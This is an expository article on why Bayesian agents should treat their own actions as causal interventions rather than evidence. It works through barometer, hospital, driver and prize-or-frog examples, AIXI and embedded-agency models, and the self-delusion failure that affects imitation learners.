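# Actions as interventions in Bayesian agents

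## Background: belief, observation and intervention

An agent is a system that chooses actions, and the world is everything that produces observations in response. A common way to describe such an agent is to give it probabilities for its beliefs and a rule for revising them when it learns a new fact. When the agent acts, it learns that it acted in this way. If it revises its beliefs on that fact as it would on any other, it can end up believing things about the world for which it has no evidence. The usual remedy, which comes from the statistics of cause and effect, is to treat the action as an intervention. The agent then changes its expectations about the action's effects but keeps its beliefs about the action's causes as they were. Some statisticians get the same result without a new rule for updating, by building the difference between acting and observing into the model. The underlying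 question is whether the ordinary rules of probability are enough for an agent that acts as well as observes.

When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls, and rain often follows. Someone who sees a low needle therefore has reason to expect rain, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger gains no such reason, although both know that the needle is in the same low position. Woodward (2007) uses the standard form of this example, in which atmospheric pressure is a common cause of the barometer's reading and the storm.

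Pedro Ortega, an artificial intelligence researcher, gives numbers for a simplified version in his web tutorial *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, where the weather acts directly on the barometer. We label the weather rain or shine and the reading low or high. Rain and shine are equally probable, and the barometer has a 3/4 chance of reading low in rain and the same chance of reading high in shine. Observing a low reading therefore raises the probability of rain from 1/2 to 3/4, while pushing the needle down leaves it at 1/2.

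### Degrees of belief

The probabilities here are degrees of belief. On this view, which Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage grounded in the choices a person makes, a probability of 3/4 for rain describes somebody's confidence and not a property of the clouds. Ortega (2014), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, takes this to be the defining feature of Bayesian probability theory. Bayes' rule governs how the confidence changes:

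P(θ | x) = P(x | θ) P(θ) / P(x)

Here x is the new fact and θ (theta) is something the subject cannot see. P(θ) is her belief about θ before she learns x, and P(x | θ) is how probable x would be if θ had a given value. P(x) is the probability of x across all values of θ, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one. Statisticians call this way of updating beliefs conditioning. A quantity like θ, which helps determine what happens but which she cannot see, is a hidden variable, and each of its possible values is a hypothesis.

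Suppose a woman buys an old barometer and wonders whether it works. Its reading matches the weather with probability 3/4 if it works and 1/2 if it is broken. She gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Her prediction that tomorrow's reading will match is a mixture, the average of the two hypotheses' predictions weighted by their probabilities: 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8. The next day she observes a match, which is evidence about a hidden variable, whether the barometer works. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it works rises to 3/8 divided by 5/8, or 3/5, and her prediction of another match rises from 0.625 to 0.65.

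The following morning it is raining, and she pushes the needle to "low" herself. The reading matches the weather again, but this match is no evidence that the barometer works, because the needle would have gone where she pushed it either way. If she entered the match into Bayes' rule like the one before, the probability that the barometer works would rise from 3/5 to 9/13, about 69 per cent, and after ten such mornings it would be about 99 per cent.

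The rule doesn't prevent the mistake because its input is only the fact that x is true, not who or what made it true. A Bayesian can fairly object that she should have conditioned on the fuller fact that she moved the needle herself. For that, her model has to include this action and some account of what follows about the barometer when she moves the needle. Causal models supply such an account.

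### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Ordinary equations do not show which variable causes the other. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with an example that follows the geneticist Sewall Wright. Suppose the severity of a symptom is y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease, β is a constant and u stands for all other influences on the symptom. The equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which makes it look as if the symptom causes the disease. To show the direction of causation, Wright in the 1920s drew a diagram next to his equations, with an arrow from disease to symptom and none back.

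A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because a missing arrow rules out any direct influence, while an arrow only allows for an influence of some unspecified size.

Take the smallest graph that matters for an agent. A hidden variable θ influences both an action a and an outcome o, and the action also influences the outcome. The graph lets one write the probability of all three together as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

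P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

Here θ is a confounder, a hidden common cause of an action and its outcome. In the barometer case, θ is the air pressure, a is the position of the needle and o is the rain, and there is no arrow from the needle to the rain.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, gave the act of setting a variable its own notation, do(a). To work out its effect, one deletes every arrow that points into a, fixes a at the chosen value, and leaves the rest of the graph alone. In terms of equations, the one that used to determine a gives way to a constant while all the others stand. In the product above, the factor P(a | θ) drops out, and what remains is

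P(θ, o | do(a)) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

This step assumes that the mechanisms are independent enough that replacing one leaves the others unchanged. For example, moving a barometer's needle by hand must not change how air pressure affects rain. Pearl has described the operation as a hypothetical, minimal intervention. If a real manipulation has side effects, the graph would need to include them.

### Two ways to average over what is hidden

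Adding up the remaining product over all values of θ gives the probability of an outcome after an intervention. This is the adjustment formula, which Pearl (2014) writes in the same form for a hidden variable that drives both treatment and result:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

The sign Σ means a sum over the values of θ. Ordinary conditioning gives a formula that differs in one place:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

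The predictions from do(a) and from plain conditioning on a both average the probability of the outcome under each hypothesis θ. With do(a), the weights are the agent's beliefs before acting, whereas plain conditioning uses beliefs already revised by the occurrence of a, so hypotheses that made a more likely gain weight. The two predictions agree whenever a carries no information about θ, as when someone sets a by tossing a coin.

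A made-up hospital example shows how much the probabilities given by observation and intervention can differ. Half the patients have a severe form of an illness and half have a mild form. The doctors can tell which is which, and give a drug to three quarters of the severe cases but only a quarter of the mild ones. With the drug, 50 per cent of severe cases and 90 per cent of mild cases recover. Without it, 40 per cent of severe cases and 80 per cent of mild cases recover, so the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups.

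| | Recovery by conditioning, P(o \| a) | Recovery by intervention, P(o \| do(a)) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 3/4 × 50 + 1/4 × 90 = 60% | 1/2 × 50 + 1/2 × 90 = 70% |
| No drug | 1/4 × 40 + 3/4 × 80 = 70% | 1/2 × 40 + 1/2 × 80 = 60% |

Anyone who reads the hospital's records without knowing about severity will correctly find that patients on the drug do worse, but using that finding to decide whether to prescribe the drug would lead to the wrong choice.

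Now a new doctor arrives who knows all these figures but cannot tell a severe case from a mild one. She tosses a coin and gives her first patient the drug. If she then treats her prescription as she would a line in the old records, she will conclude that the patient is severely ill with probability 3/4, when all that happened was a coin toss. If she treats it as an intervention, her belief stays at 1/2. The outcome is another matter. Should the patient recover, she can use that as evidence in the normal way, since

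P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

and the probability of a severe case falls from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 36 per cent. The action still has a part in this calculation, because she needs to know that the patient had the drug in order to judge what the recovery indicates. It has simply lost its own factor, the one that would have counted the prescription as a clue.

An agent therefore can't simply ignore its own actions. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, make the same point with a statistician who models a series of numbers governed by an unknown parameter θ. She observes a first number, x1, and updates her beliefs. She then draws a second number, x2, at random from her model's predictions. She would never feed x2 back into the model as data, since it only reflects what she already believed. But if the source then uses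 x2 to produce a third number, x3, she must take x2 into account to learn from x3.

Ortega and Braun compare the two candidate updates. Conditioning on all three numbers multiplies the statistician's prior belief P(θ) by P(x1 | θ), P(x2 | x1, θ) and P(x3 | x1, x2, θ). The correct update leaves out the middle term. They show that Bayes' rule yields this update if she first replaces the distribution of x2 in her model with one that produces the chosen value with certainty, because a value that was bound to occur carries no information about θ. She still conditions on everything she knows, but in a model altered to record that she picked x2 herself.

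### What the probabilities leave open

The alteration requires knowing the direction of the arrows, which the probabilities alone do not determine. Ortega's tutorial includes an alternative physics in which the barometer controls the weather. The four combinations of weather and reading have the same probabilities as in the normal world, so observation alone cannot distinguish the two worlds. But if someone pushes the needle down, the probability of rain stays at 1/2 in the world where the weather drives the barometer and rises to 3/4 in the world where the barometer drives the weather.

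Pearl concludes from cases like this that a distribution describes how things vary under fixed conditions and does not determine how it would change if somebody altered those conditions. It follows that even confounding has no purely statistical definition. One popular definition says that a confounder is a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome, but this also fits a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome, which need not be a confounder. More data of the same kind will not help either. A Bayesian's initial beliefs about the numbers in a model usually matter less as observations accumulate, but her initial causal assumptions can matter as much as they did at the start.

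An agent that treats its actions as interventions must assume some causal order. Ortega and Braun adopt a natural one, in which the hidden hypothesis is fixed before the interaction starts and each action or observation depends on that hypothesis and on everything that came earlier. Under this order, an action can affect only what comes after it. They also note that a different order could fit the same probabilities but would give a different result for the same intervention.

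### Where the question arose

The tools for reasoning about interventions come from causal inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to Wright's work in the 1920s and names two later books as especially influential, one by Pearl and one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. The economists Trygve Haavelmo, in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, in 1960, simulated interventions by changing the equations of a model. In 1993 Pearl introduced the notation Set(X = x) for an intervention, which he later changed to do(X = x). Most of this work was for an investigator outside the system who wants to know how a treatment or policy would affect other people.

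Decision theory treats the decision-maker as part of the problem. Evidential decision theory rates an action by the outcomes it indicates, P(outcome | a), while causal decision theory rates it by the outcomes it brings about. Hitchcock (2016) credits Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour with bringing graphical models to the subject in 1994 and proposing that causal decision theory be understood in terms of interventions, which makes the relevant quantity P(outcome | do(a)).

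Ortega and Daniel Braun approached the question from engineering, in work that began to appear in about 2008. They studied adaptive control, the design of controllers for systems whose behaviour the designer does not know in advance, such as a robot for exploring Mars. Decision theory normally assigns probabilities only to observations and leaves the agent to choose its actions. Ortega and Braun assigned probabilities to both. This put the agent's uncertainty about what to do in the same model as its uncertainty about the world, but it also meant that the agent could wrongly treat any of its own actions as data.

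## The agent as a pattern within the model

Every morning a driver chooses between the motorway and the back road, and then finds the road he took either clear or jammed. A model of his mornings can treat his choices in three ways. It can leave them out and describe only the traffic on each road. It can give them probabilities, as it does for the traffic. Or it can describe a universe in which the driver is one process among many. His choice can count as evidence only if the model gives it a probability, so the modeller has to decide how to treat his choices before asking how he should update his beliefs.

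### Actions as inputs

Control theory and standard reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act by seeking reward, don't model the driver's choices. They use a family of distributions over observations, one for each action. On a day without roadworks, for example, the motorway is clear with probability 90 per cent and the back road with probability 50 per cent. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the actions in such a model as indexes. An engineer who "conditions" on the motorway is picking the motorway's distribution out of the family. She hasn't learned that an uncertain event took place, because the model contains no probability that the driver takes the motorway.

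Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a double bar to mark the difference. They write ν(e || a) for the probability that an environment ν (nu) produces the percepts e when the agent takes the actions a. A percept is an observation together with a reward. Rewards matter little for the present question, so we keep the letter o. Over two steps the probability is

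ν(o1, o2 || a1, a2) = ν(o1 | a1) × ν(o2 | a1, o1, a2)

There is a factor for each observation and none for the actions. The notation also encodes the order of events. Summing the left-hand side over all values of o2 gives the probability of o1 after a1, whatever a2 is, so a later action cannot change the probability of an earlier observation.

An agent that is unsure which environment it faces gives each possible environment ν a weight w(ν), and multiplies that weight by ν(o || a) as observations come in. The same update suited the doctor who chose a treatment by tossing a coin. The agent cannot mistake its own action for evidence, because each ν assigns probabilities to observations given actions, but not to the actions themselves.

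The drawback is that the model cannot predict which road the driver will take tomorrow or explain why he took the motorway today. His choice is also not evidence, within the model, of what other drivers with similar habits are choosing at the same moment.

### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the programs that take in actions and output observations and rewards. Each hypothesis starts with the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI therefore initially favours simple worlds without ruling out complicated ones.

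As observations arrive, AIXI shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well. To choose an action, it considers every possible continuation, averaging over possible observations and assuming that it will pick the best action at each later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry this out in full. AIXI serves as a theoretical standard for what an agent could do with unlimited computation and almost no prior knowledge.

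Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not assume that the game is computing the player. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents dualistic, because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call them decoupled in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

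AIXI is also outside the world in a mathematical sense, because its own behaviour is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, those hypotheses therefore also exclude any world that contains a second AIXI, and AIXI has no guarantee of learning to predict such a world.

### Actions as data

Now suppose that a passenger keeps a log of the driver's mornings. On half of them the motorway has no roadworks, and on the other half it does. The driver hears about this on the radio before he sets off, but the log doesn't record what he heard. Without roadworks he takes the motorway 90 per cent of the time, and it is clear 90 per cent of the time. With roadworks both figures are 10 per cent. The back road is clear half the time in either case. Averaged over all mornings, the log looks like this:

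| | Clear | Jammed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Back road | 25% | 25% | 50% |

This is a joint model, which gives probabilities to actions and observations alike. Over a longer history it multiplies a factor for each action by a factor for each observation:

P(a1, o1, a2, o2) = P(a1) P(o1 | a1) P(a2 | a1, o1) P(o2 | a1, o1, a2)

Ortega and colleagues have such a model in mind when they consider recorded demonstrations by an expert, such as a driver or an operator guiding a robot arm. The model suits an onlooker well. Before the car sets off, the passenger thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the driver will take the motorway. When the driver turns onto it, she can infer that the radio probably reported no roadworks, and her confidence in a clear road rises to 82 per cent. Her inference is sound because the driver knew something that she did not. Ortega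 and colleagues note that an onlooker's predictions will converge quickly even if she is unsure at first which task the expert is performing.

Nothing in the distribution marks which symbols the model's user chooses. For example, a model fitted to records of chess games gives each move a probability based on the moves before it. Someone playing White can use it and treat Black's moves as observations. Someone playing Black can use it with the roles reversed, and a spectator can use it without choosing any moves. The probabilities are the same in all three cases. Ortega and colleagues similarly remark that in computer systems that learn to continue sequences, a single predictor can treat actions and observations uniformly, as symbols in a row. If the passenger borrows the car one morning and has no radio, the table still gives 82 per cent, and nothing in it shows that someone else is now choosing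 the road.

A joint model can also leave probabilities undefined for actions that are never taken. If the driver had never taken the back road, its row in the table would hold only zeros, and the probability that the road is clear, given that the driver takes it, would be zero divided by zero. An indexed model avoids this problem because it has a distribution for every action, whether or not anyone takes it.

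### A universe with the agent in it

Demski and Garrabrant describe embedded agents as smaller than their environment and made of similar parts. The environment may even contain copies of them. To model such an agent, one can use a hypothesis that describes everything, including the agent. Meulemans and colleagues call this a universe. Formally, a universe is still a joint model, a probability distribution over histories of actions and observations, but they interpret it as describing the laws by which the agent and its surroundings develop together, including how the agent learns and what other agents believe about it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from a related idea, an environment that can run any algorithm and simulates the agent as one such algorithm.

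Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go furthest. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will run, which may be different. They then move the agent's computation into the environment too, so the environment determines both what the agent does and how much computation it gets. This leaves no separate actions or observations. The history is a sequence of agent states π1, π2, π3, ..., and the environment produces each state with a probability ρ that depends on the earlier states.

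Orseau and Ring picture the environment as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. One tape holds the agent, and the machine uses it like any other working memory, so the agent is only the bits on that tape. They also sketch a version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a block of cells, and it does well as long as one pattern inside the block, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart. The agent may move away from its original cells as it avoids the gliders, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may blur or vanish.

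This model can express things that AIXI cannot represent, such as the agent being reprogrammed or destroyed. But it has no action variable to set, so it is poorly suited to asking what would happen if the agent acted differently. Orseau and Ring accept that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes reasoning about actions less explicit. They place genuine choice with whoever writes the initial program π1, and add that the programmers are also part of the environment. Yet their formula for the best agent compares different values of π1 without assigning them probabilities. The initial program is therefore an outside input, as an action is in control theory.

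Opinions differ on how much this model achieves. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares consider it a better fit for the real world than the traditional picture. But they also show, in a model based on formal logic, that an agent reasoning naively about its future versions can put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring concede that we know little about ρ, which represents the universe we live in, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that their framework offers no way to compute it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The question about interventions is easier to pose in the milder version, where actions and observations keep their separate places in the history.

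### Converting between the descriptions

Wyeth and Hutter define two maps between the indexed description and the joint one. Both maps use a policy π, which gives the probability of each action after each history. Here π describes how the agent behaves, whereas Orseau and Ring use the same letter for the agent's whole program.

They call one map "dual". It takes a policy and an environment and multiplies them, step by step, into a distribution over histories. On mornings without roadworks the driver's policy is 90 per cent motorway and 10 per cent back road, and the environment makes the two roads clear with probabilities 90 and 50 per cent. Multiplying gives these four numbers:

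| No roadworks | Clear | Jammed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 90% |
| Back road | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 10% |

The other map, "env", goes the opposite way, from a distribution over histories to an environment. It keeps only the probability of each observation given everything before it, including the latest action. With a single step, this means dividing each entry in a row by the row's total. The motorway row gives 81/90, or 90 per cent, and the back-road row gives 5/10, or 50 per cent, as in the original environment. The result no longer contains the policy. If the driver had taken the motorway on only one morning in ten, the table would look different, but "env" would extract the same environment from it.

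The extraction has been harmless so far because there was one policy and one environment, but it becomes a problem when the distribution is a mixture. If one applies "env" to the passenger's full log, the motorway is clear with probability 41/50, or 82 per cent. If one instead extracts the environment separately for mornings with and without roadworks and then averages the two, the probability is (90 + 10)/2, or 50 per cent. The probability for the back road is 50 per cent either way, so whether the motorway looks better depends on whether one extracts the environment before or after mixing.

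Meulemans and colleagues generalise this example. Two universes are equally probable. In the first, a certain action and a certain observation each occur with probability 1 − ε, independently of each other. In the second, they occur independently with probability ε each. Extracting first and then averaging gives the observation a probability of 1/2 after that action, while averaging first gives 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). The motorway figures are the case ε = 1/10. As ε approaches zero, the probability from averaging first approaches 1. At ε = 1/2, the action gives no information about which universe is the actual one, and both methods give 1/2.

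### When the policy is a clue to the environment

The gap arises because the driver's policy and the state of the motorway are correlated. With averaging first, taking the motorway raises the probability that there are no roadworks from 1/2 to 9/10. To see how much depends on this correlation, suppose somebody knows the same two policies and two environments but thinks either policy could occur in either environment. She then has four hypotheses instead of the passenger's two.

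| | The passenger's prior | Independent prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly motorway, no roadworks | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Mostly motorway, roadworks | 0 | 1/4 |
| Mostly back road, no roadworks | 0 | 1/4 |
| Mostly back road, roadworks | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of no roadworks, given the motorway | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| Probability of a clear road, given the motorway | 82% | 50% |

With the independent prior, the driver's choice raises her probability that he mostly takes the motorway but doesn't change her beliefs about the roadworks. Her prediction is the same 50 per cent that she would reach by leaving the driver out of the model.

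This holds in general, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. If the prior weight of each pair is the product w(π) w(ν), the double sum over policies and environments splits into two separate sums:

P(a, o) = Σ w(π) w(ν) π(a) ν(o || a) = [Σ w(π) π(a)] × [Σ w(ν) ν(o || a)]

The first bracket is the probability of the action. Conditioning on the action means dividing by that probability, so the first bracket cancels and leaves the second, which is the decoupled agent's prediction. The same happens at every later step, because each action changes only the weights of the policies and each observation changes only the weights of the environments. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with such a prior, if it plans its actions fully, behaves exactly like a decoupled one. Wyeth and Hutter's corresponding result for AIXI is that "env" returns AIXI's mixture of environments, up to a constant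 factor, when the pair (π, ν) has weight 2^(−K(π)) × 2^(−K(ν)).

An agent can therefore have a detailed model of itself and remain decoupled. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future actions but keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the world. A general joint prior assigns weights directly to whole histories, or to whole universes, and those weights need not factor into a policy weight and a world weight. Meulemans and colleagues measure the dependence between policy and world by comparing the weight of a pair with the product of the separate weights. For the driver, the pair has weight 1/2 and the product is 1/2 × 1/2. The ratio is two, which corresponds to one bit of shared information, because anyone who learns his policy also learns whether there are roadworks. Meulemans and colleagues base their embedded agents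 on joint priors of this kind, and Wyeth and Hutter do the same for a variant they call joint AIXI.

However, the tie is a property of the hypotheses, and the distribution over histories may not reveal it. The passenger's log would contain the same numbers if the driver tossed a coin each morning and the motorway were clear with probability 82 per cent whatever the radio reported. A single policy and a single environment would then account for the whole table, and 82 per cent would be the right figure for anybody who took the motorway, with or without a radio. Extracting the environment from each hypothesis before averaging does not remove the ambiguity, because one of the hypotheses might be this table itself. Wyeth and Hutter find that a universal mixture built in that order seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory.

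## How an agent misleads itself by learning from its own action

A passenger who borrows the driver's car and has no radio would be wrong to be 82 per cent confident that the motorway is clear, because that figure comes from mornings when the driver knew about the roadworks. Ortega and colleagues show this mistake in a very small example, the prize-or-frog problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the player wants the prize.

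### Two boxes and an expert

Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the number of the box that the player opens, and o what the player finds. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert, who knows θ, always opens the right one. This gives a joint model with three parts:

P(θ) = 1/2 for each box

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0

P(prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0

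Somebody who watches the expert without knowing θ can't predict which box he will open, since P(a = 1) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. Once he opens box 1, though, she can work out where the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

To predict what he will find, she averages over θ with these new weights:

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

She is right to be certain, because the expert never misses.

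Now an imitator takes the expert's place. It has the same model but doesn't know θ. It chooses the way the model predicts the expert would, which here means picking a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on a = 1, it repeats the onlooker's calculation and becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Before looking inside, it would pay almost £10 for a ticket that pays £10 if it has found the prize, although the ticket is worth only £5.

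Ortega and colleagues call this kind of false belief a self-delusion and think language models are prone to it too. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers, who slow down when ice is forecast. Without the forecast, the car could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice on the road. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader who knows which way a share price will move. A program trained on his trades but not on what he knew expects a profit whether it buys or sells.

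The imitator is mistaken even before it chooses a box. In every history that the model allows, whoever opens a box finds the prize, so the imitator starts with P(prize) = 1 even though it doesn't know which box to open.

If the imitator treats its choice as an intervention, it replaces P(a | θ) with a distribution Q(a) that is the same for both values of θ, because θ had no influence on its choice. Bayes' rule then gives

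P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = Q(1) × 1/2 / (Q(1) × 1/2 + Q(1) × 1/2) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Suppose the agent now looks into box 1 and finds the frog. An intervening agent concludes that the prize is in box 2, but a conditioning agent can't conclude anything. If the prize were in box 1, there would be no frog there, and if it were in box 2, the expert would never have opened box 1. Both hypotheses have probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

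### The two posteriors

Ortega and colleagues trace the error to a single factor by comparing the agent's beliefs about θ after it acts and sees the result. The sums run over every value θ′ of the hidden variable.

| Own action as evidence | Own action as intervention |
|---|---|
| P(θ \| a, o) = P(θ) **P(a \| θ)** P(o \| θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) **P(a \| θ′)** P(o \| θ′, a) | P(θ \| do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o \| θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o \| θ′, a) |

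The intervention removes the factor P(a | θ) and changes nothing else. Over a longer history, the conditioning agent multiplies in one such factor for every action it has taken, while the intervening agent changes its beliefs only when a new observation arrives.

Ortega and Braun derive the conditioning agent from a reasonable criterion: its probabilities should differ as little as possible, on average, from those of the expert who suits the actual environment. For a passive observer, this criterion leads to ordinary Bayesian prediction. If the designer applies it unchanged to an agent that acts, the result is a mixture of experts that updates on its own actions.

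### How the error persists

In the simple version, finding a single frog exposes the delusion. A more realistic agent is rarely so certain, and it gets several tries. Suppose the expert chooses the right box only 90 per cent of the time. The player can't see clearly into the box and relies on a lamp, which shows green for the prize and red for the frog and is accurate 70 per cent of the time. The prize stays in the same box, and the player chooses repeatedly.

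Say that the prize is in box 1, and that the imitator happens to open box 2 and sees a red lamp. It began with even odds. Under conditioning, its odds for box 2, the wrong box, become

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 9 × 3/7 ≈ 3.9

The factor of 9 comes from the choice, since an expert is nine times as likely to open box 2 when the prize is there as when it isn't. The factor of 3/7 comes from the red lamp, which is evidence against box 2. The intervening agent counts only the lamp, so its odds are 3/7 and it gives box 2, the wrong box, a probability of 30 per cent. The conditioning agent also counts its own choice as evidence and gives box 2 a probability of 79 per cent.

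Each agent then makes its next choice by predicting what the expert would do. If it assigns probability p to box 2, it opens box 2 with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). The table shows an agent that repeatedly opens the wrong box and sees red each time.

| Wrong openings so far | Conditioning: belief in wrong box | Conditioning: chance of opening it next | Intervening: belief in wrong box | Intervening: chance of opening it next |
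|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 74% | 30% | 34% |
| 2 | 94% | 85% | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 98% | 89% | 7% | 16% |

A misleading green lamp would have multiplied the conditioning agent's odds by 9 × 7/3 = 21. Whatever colour the lamp shows, this agent becomes more confident in the box it has just opened. Only opening box 1 could change its mind, and it opens box 1 less often as it becomes more confident in box 2.

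When the agent is nearly certain of box 2, it opens that box in about nine rounds out of ten. Suppose that in ten such rounds, seven lamps are accurate and three are misleading. The nine wrong choices and one right choice multiply the odds for box 2 by 9⁸, and the lamps multiply them by (3/7)⁴, so the odds grow by a factor of about 1.5 million. The agent is now locked into its wrong belief and fails as often as the expert succeeds. An intervening agent doesn't treat its own choices as evidence about the boxes, so it recovers from a bad start. After the same ten lamps, its odds for box 2 would have fallen to about a thirtieth of their previous value.

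Ortega and colleagues ran a larger version with a five-armed bandit, a gambling machine with five levers. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. When a conditioning agent pulls an arm and gets nothing, it multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than any particular other, is the best by 6 for the pull and by 1/3 for the failure, so the odds double.

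In one run of twenty rounds, the conditioning agent pulled arm 3 in every round but one. It won only five times and never tried the best arm. In another run it settled mostly on arm 2, which was not the best arm either. In the third it happened to settle on the best arm, and an observer would have taken it for a good imitator. The agent that treated its actions as interventions tried several arms first in all three of its runs, then chose the best one in at least four of the last five rounds.

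Three short runs of each kind are weak evidence, but *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar bandit much more thoroughly. It varied how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was false, and compared each learner with the expert after 2,000 rounds, averaging over 100 trials. In the bad settings, the conditioning learner picked an arm at random and stuck with it, so it was right one time in five. The intervening learner matched the expert in every setting except the one where the feedback was false exactly half the time and therefore carried no information.

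They also found that a small change in either error rate could move the conditioning learner from success to failure. The two-box example shows why the change is abrupt. Suppose the lamp is accurate 90 per cent of the time and the expert only 70 per cent. Opening the wrong box and seeing red then multiplies the odds for that box by 7/3 × 1/9, or about 0.26, so the conditioning agent recovers too. The change happens when expert and lamp are equally accurate. Vuorio and colleagues find a similar boundary with five arms, where conditioning matches the expert only if the expert's choices are noisier than the environment. A more accurate expert therefore puts a conditioning imitator at greater risk of misleading itself.

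### Testing the premises

The argument against conditioning has two premises: the factor P(a | θ) describes someone who chose with information about θ, and the imitator chose without any. If both are true, the factor doesn't describe the imitator's choice and shouldn't be used to update its beliefs.

Whether P(a | θ) describes an informed chooser depends on where the model came from. Douglas and colleagues varied this in an experiment with a simulated padlock that has fifteen switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings for the other five were random. The experts knew the whole code. A small predictive model trained on their games could learn the ten fixed settings but could only guess the other five. It also learned that the padlock opens after an expert sets the last switches, and it predicted that the padlock would open after its own guesses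 too.

Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's predictions of success and the truth. When they trained the model further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, the gap shrank from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of finding the code hardly moved, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because the extra training did not reveal the hidden settings. The predictions improved because the new data came from an uninformed chooser, and for such data P(a | θ) no longer favours the setting that the agent happened to choose.

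The premise that the imitator chose without information needs qualifying when there are many rounds. After a while, the intervening agent opens the right box most of the time, and somebody who couldn't see the lamps could learn from its choices where the prize is. The agent itself can't learn anything more from them, because its choices depend on θ only through the lamps, which it has already taken into account. This is how Swamy and colleagues justify leaving out the action factor. The argument therefore requires that the choice contain no information about θ beyond what the agent's beliefs already include.

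People may not always meet that condition. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw model how a person judges whether a decision she has just made was correct. They treat this judgement as a second inference, about her own performance, in which her action contributes to her confidence. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments that fit this idea. People's confidence tracked their performance better when they had information about their own action before rating their confidence.

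An agent has reason to learn from its own action if the action draws on evidence that has not reached its beliefs. Suppose the imitator picks its box on a hunch that is right 60 per cent of the time, and its beliefs don't yet include the hunch. After choosing, it should multiply its odds for that box by 60/40, or 1.5, rather than by 9, as it would if an expert had chosen.

Even when both premises hold, the agent can leave out the factor only if it recognises the action as its own. Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain's motor system sends a copy of each command to the sensory system, so that the brain doesn't mistake its own movements for outside events. This is one proposed explanation for why people can't tickle themselves.

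### When conditioning does no harm

If the imitator can see where the prize is, conditioning on its action gives the same result as intervening on it. The imitator already knows θ, so its choice can't change its belief about θ, and P(o | θ, a) equals P(o | θ, do(a)).

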